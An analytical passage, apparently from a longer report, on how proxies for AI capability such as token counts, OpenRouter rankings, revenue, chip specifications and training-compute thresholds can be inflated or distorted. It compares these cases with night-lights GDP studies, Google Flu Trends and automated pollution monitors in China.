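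Even if Meta provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue and all its tokens were useless, removing them would lower the revenue-based estimate by only 15 · log10(1/0.95) = 0.33 points. With a gain of 0.2, the nowcast would fall by less than 0.1 points. Luria, an analyst interviewed in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), also doubted that the large technology companies supplied a disproportionate share of the developers' revenue.

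Customers' staff did the padding, and Anthropic didn't have to distort anything to benefit. A developer's own staff could affect some figures too. Munis reports that the top user on OpenAI's internal leaderboard went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Those tokens bring in no revenue, but they would raise a published token total that included internal use.

### OpenRouter's ranking

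OpenRouter publishes a daily ranking of models by tokens, and developers have an interest in doing well on it. OpenRouter adds the tokens in customers' prompts to those in the models' answers, and lists the top 50 public models each day, with one more row for everything else. Each provider's own software counts the tokens, so the same text can produce different counts in different rows. OpenRouter therefore warns against directly comparing rows from different providers.

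OpenRouter records the number of tokens for every request and uses this metadata in its ranking, so customers don't choose whether to be counted. It offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use the content of their prompts and answers to improve its product. Customers are counted whether or not they accept the discount, and it applies to all models alike, so it gives no model an advantage.

Free offers have a much larger effect because the ranking includes free tokens. In one edition of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, a free version of Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash ranked second with 416 billion tokens, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose customers paid for their 552 billion. Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked fifth as a free preview, with 1.1 trillion tokens a week.

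Xiaomi first tested MiMo-V2-Pro on the router under another name, "Hunter Alpha", as OpenAI did with "Optimus Alpha". By April 1, under its own name, the model ranked first with 4.65 trillion tokens a week. That lead may not have lasted, because Codesota lists 9.9 trillion for all of Xiaomi's models over the four weeks to mid-April. If the 4.65-trillion week fell in that period, the other three weeks averaged at most 1.75 trillion, so traffic must have been far lower before or after that week. The two sites may have counted tokens differently, and neither explains the change.

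These offers are promotion. The requests are real, and customers had some use for the answers, at least when they were free. The count is accurate but misleading as a measure of quality. Deception would mean sending requests that no customer wanted, to make a model look popular. No such case seems to be on the public record for OpenRouter, but that is limited reassurance because outsiders can't see the accounts.

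*The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings* is an outsider's attempt to investigate why Tencent's Hy3 preview reached first place by a wide margin when its quality didn't seem to justify it. The chart for the paid version starts on May 8, presumably when the free period ended, and usage held steady for weeks afterwards. The post concludes that the traffic was "organic (or very expensive to fake)".

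Steady paid use is good evidence against a purely promotional spike. The cost of buying tokens is weaker evidence against gaming than it appears, because a developer that bought its own model's tokens would get most of the money back as the seller. At the listed price of Tencent's model, $0.10 per million input tokens, a trillion tokens a day cost $100,000. The developer would lose only OpenRouter's fee of about 5%, or $5,000 a day, plus the cost of running the model. Nothing suggests that Tencent did this, and a very low price is enough to explain heavy use for easy tasks.

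Cheap models changed OpenRouter's token counts in 2026. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that traffic nearly tripled after March, to about 250 trillion tokens a month, while OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60%. Those two figures imply that income rose only about 20%, but Asplund's estimate of 29% growth a month for four months implies that it nearly tripled, so at least one of the estimates must be off. Either way, OpenRouter's token count rose sharply during the same months in which large companies were telling their staff to use fewer tokens, and a forecaster watching only OpenRouter would have seen no sign of those cutbacks.

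### Chips designed to fit the export rules

US export controls on AI chips offer a cleaner case, because both the rules and the chips' specifications are public. The controls of October 2022 applied to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

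About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800 in China. The A800 was an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with the same slower link. Nvidia made its purpose clear by saying that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control.

The October 2023 rules dropped the link test. They required a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, and set lower limits that also depended on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its score of 2,368 is 1.3% below one of the new limits, 2,400. Nvidia also made a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, the 4090 D. The original scores about 5,285 and the 4090 D about 4,708, which is below the 4,800 limit.

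The table compares each data-centre chip for China with the original, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip for China | Original | 8-bit operations per second | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| H800 | H100 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| H20 | H100 | 15% | 100% | about 119% |

Nvidia reduced the specifications that the rule measured and left most of the others unchanged. The cuts were real, and no specification was false, but they limited the chips' uses less than the legal measure might suggest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the model was competitive with leading American ones at its release in December 2024.

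A series counted in H100-equivalents would not have shown the 2022 change, because an H800 performs as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. After 2023 the same series is very sensitive to the law, because both are based on operations per second. If a Chinese company with $12 billion to spend switches from H100s at $25,000 each to H20s at $12,000, it gets 1 million chips instead of 480,000 for the same money. Measured in H100-equivalents, however, its purchase falls from 480,000 to 150,000, while total memory bandwidth rises about two and a half times.

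The fall of more than two-thirds in H100-equivalents is a fair guide to the loss of training capacity. Inference depends more on how fast a chip reads memory, and the H20 matches the H100 there. China's capacity to serve users could therefore keep growing while its capacity to train models fell behind.

Nvidia said that China and the other places affected by the 2023 rules had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. In the following quarter, China's share was a mid-single-digit percentage. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue still rose, from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion, as buyers elsewhere bought more chips. A forecaster using only world sales would have missed the collapse in sales to China.

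In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. Again, no one padded or hid any figures. These are structural breaks of the kind Lucas described.

### Thresholds for training compute

Two widely used legal thresholds are based on the number of operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. California also makes revenue, another possible indicator of capability, a legal threshold by placing heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million,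 a level the leading developers passed long ago.

If developers were keeping their training runs below a compute threshold, there should be an unusual number of models just under it and a gap just above. Economists use this test, called bunching, to study how taxpayers respond to tax brackets. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution of incomes away from a bracket threshold and check whether the number of taxpayers near the threshold departs from the curve.

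The bunching test works for tax because the authorities have millions of exact incomes. Perhaps a few dozen AI models are near each compute threshold, and most of their compute figures are outside estimates. Suppose ten developers stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, and outsiders could estimate each run only to within a factor of three. The estimates would spread from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25, so the cluster would look like ordinary scatter on both sides of the threshold. There seems to be no published bunching test for AI models, and one that used public data would have little chance of detecting bunching.

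Public figures show no clear sign of models clustering just below the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released more than a year before the EU adopted its law, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Meta stated in July 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B had used 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold, which was widely known in the industry by then. DeepSeek V3 is well below the threshold, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the standard rule of thumb of multiplying active parameters by training tokens and by six. But with 2,048 slowed chips, DeepSeek had an obvious reason to keep its training run small regardless of European law.

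The dates around the threshold of 10^26 operations can misleadingly suggest that developers waited for a reporting rule to end before crossing it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Epoch's estimates put the leading models of 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Grok 3, which was above the threshold, appeared in February 2025, less than a month after the order ended.

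Hardware is a better explanation. xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s from September 2024. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips perform about 10^26 16-bit operations in 30 days. Elon Musk said in early January 2025 that the first stage of Grok 3's training was complete. So xAI very probably crossed the order's threshold while the order was still in force, as soon as it had a large enough cluster. OpenAI's change of training methods is also enough to explain GPT-5's apparently smaller training run, without attributing it to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began five days before GPT-5 came out.

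### Fewer published figures

A larger problem for forecasters is that developers have stopped publishing training compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave no figure, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic have also not published figures for their recent leading models.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may be due to the researchers revising the questions between the two editions.

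OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute seven months before the executive order, and before EU negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold. Competition was reason enough to withhold it then. Regulation may have strengthened the habit since, because a published figure could put a developer over a legal threshold, but no public document shows that it did.

The gaps in the published figures aren't random either. Developers that release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Meta (with Llama), have been the most willing to describe their training, and their models have usually been behind the best closed ones. A series built only from published figures would therefore increasingly track models behind the frontier. A Kalman filter can skip missing figures, but it can't detect from the gaps alone that the missing models are the ones at the frontier.

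Regulators may end up better informed than forecasters. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the compute they used and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. If enough models were near the compute threshold, the AI Office could run a proper bunching test with far smaller measurement errors. The public should learn less, because the Act's published list of models with systemic risk would not show how many operations each model took to train.

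### How quickly outsiders could tell

The delay between a change in behaviour and its discovery varied from days to years. It depended mainly on who held the detailed records.

| Figure | What changed it | Speed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tokens at Meta and Amazon | Rankings and pressure from managers | A few months | A leaked total for Meta, none for Amazon |
| Tokens per model on OpenRouter | Free previews, low prices, tests under other names | Days to weeks | Daily counts and list prices, but not who sent the requests |
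| Performance of chips sold to China | Export rules | Weeks to months | The rules and full specifications |
| Published training compute | Competition, possibly regulation | Years | That a figure was missing, but seldom why |

The first row is the most serious for a nowcast. Microsoft's leaderboard dates from January 2026, and Amazon began tracking tokens early in the year, but The Information's story, based on a leak, didn't come out until April. Someone estimating capability for the first quarter would have had to treat all of that token growth as ordinary demand. They couldn't have corrected the estimate even then, because the leak didn't reveal what share of the tokens employees had wasted.

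## Proxies under manipulation in economics, health and pollution data

Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the tokens Meta's staff used were padding, because they had no better record to check the total against. Researchers in other fields have sometimes had better records. They have checked countries' reported growth against satellite images, Google's flu estimates against doctors' reports, and Chinese cities' pollution readings against those from automatic monitors.

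### Night lights and national income

Richer places tend to use more light at night, and satellites record it almost everywhere. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, used these images to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts. Leaving out constants, they treat official growth z and growth in lights x as two noisy signals of true growth y:

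z = y + e_z

x = β·y + e_x

estimate of y = λ·z + (1 − λ)·ψ·x

Here e_z and e_x are errors, and β is how strongly lights respond to income. The slope ψ comes from regressing official growth on growth in lights. Across 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, it was about 0.3, so a 10% rise in light predicts a 3% rise in income. The official figures are themselves unreliable, but their errors add noise without biasing the slope if those errors are unrelated to the lights.

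The weight λ depends on the size of the errors, as the gain does in a Kalman filter. Henderson and colleagues found that official growth and growth predicted from lights should get roughly equal weight in countries with poor accounts. Lights add little where the accounts are good.

According to *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013), official figures showed Burundi's economy shrinking by 0.3% a year between 1992 and 2006, while nighttime lights implied growth of 2.9% a year. Giving the two estimates equal weight yields growth of 1.3% a year. Over 14 years, that compounds to growth of 20%, compared with a 4% contraction at the official rate.

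The method needs two assumptions that the data can't supply. The two series provide three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the model has four unknowns: β, the variance of true growth and the two error variances. Henderson and colleagues therefore had to assume how reliable official figures are in countries with good accounts. They also assumed, as their working paper states, that errors in the lights are uncorrelated with errors in the accounts. This is plausible, since cloud cover, for example, has no obvious effect on how a statistical office measures growth.

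### How far autocracies overstate growth

Henderson and colleagues noticed that Myanmar's reported GDP had grown much faster than its lights and remarked, without pursuing the point, that its regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth". *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) tests for such exaggeration by comparing autocracies with democracies. A government can influence its statistical office, but it has little reason or ability to fake the light seen from space. If autocracies exaggerate growth and democracies don't, the same growth in lights should come with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies.

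The regression is roughly:

ln(GDP) = φ·ln(lights) + δ·A·ln(lights) + γ·A + country effect + year effect + error

A measures how autocratic the country is, based on Freedom House's ratings. The country effects remove permanent differences between countries, such as a habit of lighting every motorway, and the year effects remove changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. The coefficient δ measures how much more reported GDP rises with lights as a country becomes more autocratic. If exaggeration is the only reason the elasticity differs, autocracies overstate growth by δ·A/φ. For example, if the elasticity were 0.30 in democracies and 0.405 in autocracies, the overstatement would be 35%.

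That is also Martinez's main estimate. The Becker Friedman Institute says in its summary of the study that the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and that a true growth rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The 35% applies to the growth rate, so the gap between reported and true GDP has to widen every year. Overstating GDP by a constant percentage would not affect growth rates. With true growth of 5%, reported GDP would be about 30% too high after 16 years.

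An earlier version from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, used data for 179 countries up to 2008 and found a smaller overstatement, between 15% and 30% in the most autocratic regimes. Correcting for even this raised the number of countries rated free by Freedom House among the 20 fastest-growing from four to nine. China's economy more than tripled over the period in official data, but grew slightly less than 2.5-fold after the correction.

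### Objections to the 35%

The most obvious alternative explanation is that autocracies grow in ways that produce less light. A country that expands its mines will look different at night from one that builds suburbs. Martinez allowed for changes in the mix of industries, urbanisation and access to electricity, and the gap between regimes remained. Differences in income and the quality of statistical offices didn't explain it either.

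Hu and Yao (2019), in *Illuminating Economic Growth*, allow the relation between lights and income to be nonlinear and to vary with location. If autocracies happen to be in places where lights respond weakly to income, using a single elasticity for all countries would make their GDP figures look inflated even when they were accurate. The older satellite sensors used in these studies also blur light across neighbouring areas. In the Philippines, estimates of typhoon damage are more than 50% larger with data from those sensors than with data from newer satellites. Such errors would bias Martinez's comparison only if they differed between regimes, and he found similar results after allowing for location and changes of satellite.

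The best evidence for manipulation is that the gap is larger when governments have more to gain from exaggerating growth. It widens in years of low growth and in the year before elections. Among poor countries that started out eligible for cheap international loans and grants, it appears only after they become too rich to qualify, when exaggerating growth no longer puts that aid at risk.

The gap also varies with how easily outsiders can check the data. Martinez found it in investment and government spending, which rely on government data, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check. Differences in economic structure could explain some of this pattern, but it is hard to see why they would follow both the incentives and the opportunities for cheating. The gap is also absent in countries that subscribe to a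 demanding International Monetary Fund standard for publishing statistics, though this is weaker evidence because honest governments may be more willing to subscribe.

Chan and co-authors found that democracies over-report growth too, and that a 1% overstatement is followed by a 0.5% increase in the share of voters who intend to support the government. Martinez therefore uses democracies as a baseline and measures only how much more autocracies overstate growth. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, autocracies would overstate it by about 42%.

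The official figures also change long after publication. Goes, a political scientist at Colorado State University, notes that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank published four different values for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, ranging from 1.47% to 18.2%. An analyst could mistake an ordinary revision of this size for manipulation, or dismiss manipulation as an ordinary revision. Martinez reports that the gap between regimes persists as the data are revised.

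China is the hardest case for his conclusion. Its official growth barely slowed in 2015, from 7.2% to 6.8%, despite a stock market crash and a currency devaluation. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, many commentators cited a 2007 conversation in which Li Keqiang, the future premier, said he preferred to judge the economy of the province he was running by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead of GDP. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to estimate how much weight to give each of several Chinese indicators. Their estimates suggest that growth may have been higher than the government reported.

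Two careful studies used the same kind of satellite data and reached opposite conclusions about China. Martinez relies on the average relation across many countries, while Clark and colleagues combine indicators for China alone. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate growth on average is quite strong, but the 35% estimate depends on the sample and the model, and it can't be applied with confidence to a particular country. An analyst who suspects one AI developer of inflating its figures would face the same difficulty.

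### Google Flu Trends

In the United States, official flu data come from doctors who report how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the results with a delay of about two weeks. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate the current figure from searches:

logit(share of visits) = β0 + β1·logit(share of searches) + error

The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The share of searches is for 45 terms, which Google chose from 50 million candidates because they best fitted past CDC data.

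Google had only 1,152 data points against which to test 50 million search terms. A test that let through one unrelated term in a million would still let through 50, more than Google used. The engineers found terms about high-school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season, and removed them by hand, but they couldn't recognise every coincidence. The resulting model partly detected winter rather than flu, and it completely missed a new strain that spread outside the usual season in 2009.

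After Google changed the model later that year, a different error appeared. Lazer, a political scientist, and three co-authors reported in *Science* in March 2014 that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, Google's estimate was 2.3 times the official figure.

The errors also followed a pattern. One week's error helped predict the next, and the size of the errors varied with the season. A simple statistical correction would have removed much of this. The table gives the average absolute error of three models on data that hadn't been used to fit them, in percentage points of doctor visits:

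| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data with a seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with a correction for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

The simple forecast from older official data had a 36% smaller error than Google's model. Even three-week-old CDC data were more accurate than Google's model. But adding Google's estimates to the official data reduced the simple forecast's error by 25%. A proxy can therefore be less accurate than the simple alternative and still be worth including, as long as the forecaster keeps correcting it.

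Media coverage of flu may have caused some of the unnecessary searches. Lazer and his co-authors thought it couldn't explain two years of errors, since the model had performed adequately during earlier flu scares. They considered changes in Google's search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google began suggesting additional search terms, which could lead someone searching for flu to search for treatments too. In February 2012, it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, were closely correlated with the model's errors.

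The timing fits too, because the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first change. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Google never published its 45 search terms and outsiders could only study similar ones.

The failure of Google Flu Trends was a structural break without any gaming. Google was improving its search product, people with coughs were using it, and no one gained by making flu look more common than it was. An audit of the search logs would have confirmed that every search was real. Google reworked the model again in late 2013, but Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reports that an early analysis of the next season suggested the problem was still there.

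API traffic is vulnerable in the same way, because a coding tool that sends more text with each request raises the token count even if its users want the same work. The rise in agentic requests on OpenRouter changed what a token count indicates at least as much as Google's suggestions changed what a search indicates.

The correction that would have helped Google is harder to apply to AI. Forecasters could compare Google's estimates with official figures in each of the 108 weeks. Someone nowcasting the ECI once a quarter would have had about eight comparisons in that time. Suppose the indicator's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier worked example, and the ECI's own error has a standard deviation of 2 points. If errors are independent from quarter to quarter, a constant bias of 4 points would reach two standard errors after five quarters. A bias of 2 points, equal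 to more than six weeks of progress, would take 20 quarters (five years).

### Automatic pollution monitors in China

China's central government gave local governments targets for reducing air pollution, rewarded those that met them, and relied on the same local governments to report pollution levels. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) calls this a classic principal-agent problem, in which stronger incentives encourage officials to do better but also to cheat. As part of its "war on pollution", the central government then installed monitors that recorded pollution automatically.

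Cities switched to the new monitors on different days. *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates in 654 regression discontinuity designs. Each design compares reported pollution just before and just after the switch, allowing for any trend. Air quality changes with the weather and the season, but installing a new monitor should not make it jump that day. Because the dates differ between cities, a national event such as a holiday can't easily explain the results.

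Reported concentrations of PM10, the airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the new readings were correct, cities had previously been reporting about 74% of the true level. (The 35% has no connection with Martinez's figure for GDP.)

A new instrument could also give higher readings because it works differently. Greenstone and colleagues found larger jumps in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, as one would expect if officials who struggled to meet their targets or prioritized economic growth had cheated more. Poorer cities may also have had worse equipment, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it makes a uniform difference between instruments an unlikely explanation.

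The false readings did some harm. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the air was cleaner than it was.

Automation made the series more accurate but also introduced a break in the data. Anyone comparing pollution before and after the switch without knowing about it would have concluded that the air had suddenly become much worse. Automatic monitors can also be tampered with. In 2016, officials in Xi'an blocked the sensors with cotton, and they later went to prison for it.

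OpenRouter's counts are the closest thing in AI to an automatic pollution monitor, because the router records requests as they pass through it and developers can't type in a higher number. But a developer can still raise its count by giving its model away or buying its own tokens, and the router will record those requests correctly. Similarly, a city could spray water around a pollution monitor to keep dust out of the air there. The reading would be accurate for that spot but misleading about the city as a whole.

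A share prospectus replaces announced revenue figures with detailed accounts. Of the two largest developers, only Anthropic has published one so far, and its accounts matched the run rates it had announced earlier. This is reassuring about Anthropic, but it is only one company, and its own finance staff prepared both sets of figures. If other developers file accounts on different dates, an analyst could check whether their reported growth drops at each filing. A drop would show that the earlier figures were too high. If there were no drop, the analyst would still not know whether customers had needed all the tokens they paid for.

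### Comparing hard and soft figures in AI

Martinez's method is a divergence test, in which the analyst compares a figure that is easy to fake with one that is hard to fake and looks for gaps that grow with the incentive to cheat. An AI version could compare run rates or token totals, in place of reported GDP, with data-centre construction and power use, in place of night lights.

A simple version uses only ranks. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) subtracts each Chinese city's rank in reported GDP from its rank in night lights. A city that is 50th in lights but 30th in GDP scores 20, which suggests that its GDP may be overstated. The ranks need fewer assumptions than the paper's main measure of manipulation, which assumes a particular relation between lights and GDP, but the results are consistent. This method is hard to apply to AI developers because,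 of the five whose compute Epoch AI estimates, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published revenue figures that are even roughly comparable.

The test can easily raise a false alarm, as those two companies also show. Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in the year to the first nine months of 2026, which in logarithms was about 1.8 times the growth of its compute spending. OpenAI's ratio for revenue and compute in 2025 was between 0.8 and 1.0. Applied mechanically, Martinez's formula would imply that Anthropic overstated its growth by 70% to 120% compared with OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts support its revenue figures, so the difference must have other causes, such as the years compared, higher margins or a larger share of chips serving customers.

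Martinez could rule out many such causes because he had up to 22 years of data for each of 184 countries, or about 4,000 observations. His checks on timing and outside verification would be easier to copy. An analyst could check whether a developer's reported revenue rises relative to its compute just before a funding round and falls back afterwards. They could also compare figures that a second company records, such as sales of Claude through Amazon, with figures only the developer sees, such as its total token count. Chip sales are relatively easy to verify this way because the buyer also records the purchase, and the chips need power. But sales that Nvidia funds by investing in its own customers would pass this check, since both companies would record a real sale.

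The method of Henderson and colleagues is harder to apply to AI because it depends on independent errors. Errors in satellite data are unrelated to errors in a country's accounts, but a developer short of chips serves fewer tokens and earns less revenue, so both indicators can understate capability at once.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that no official body publishes a definitive measure of AI capability. Flu forecasters could wait two weeks for the CDC's figure, and the new monitors in China measured the air directly. The ECI is itself an estimate from benchmarks, which developers also have strong reasons to do well on. If revenue rises quickly while the ECI stays flat, customers may be wasting tokens, companies may be adopting older models, or the models may have improved in ways the benchmarks miss. If the ECI rises while revenue stays flat, developers may have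 trained their models to do well on the tests, in which case revenue would be the more reliable measure.
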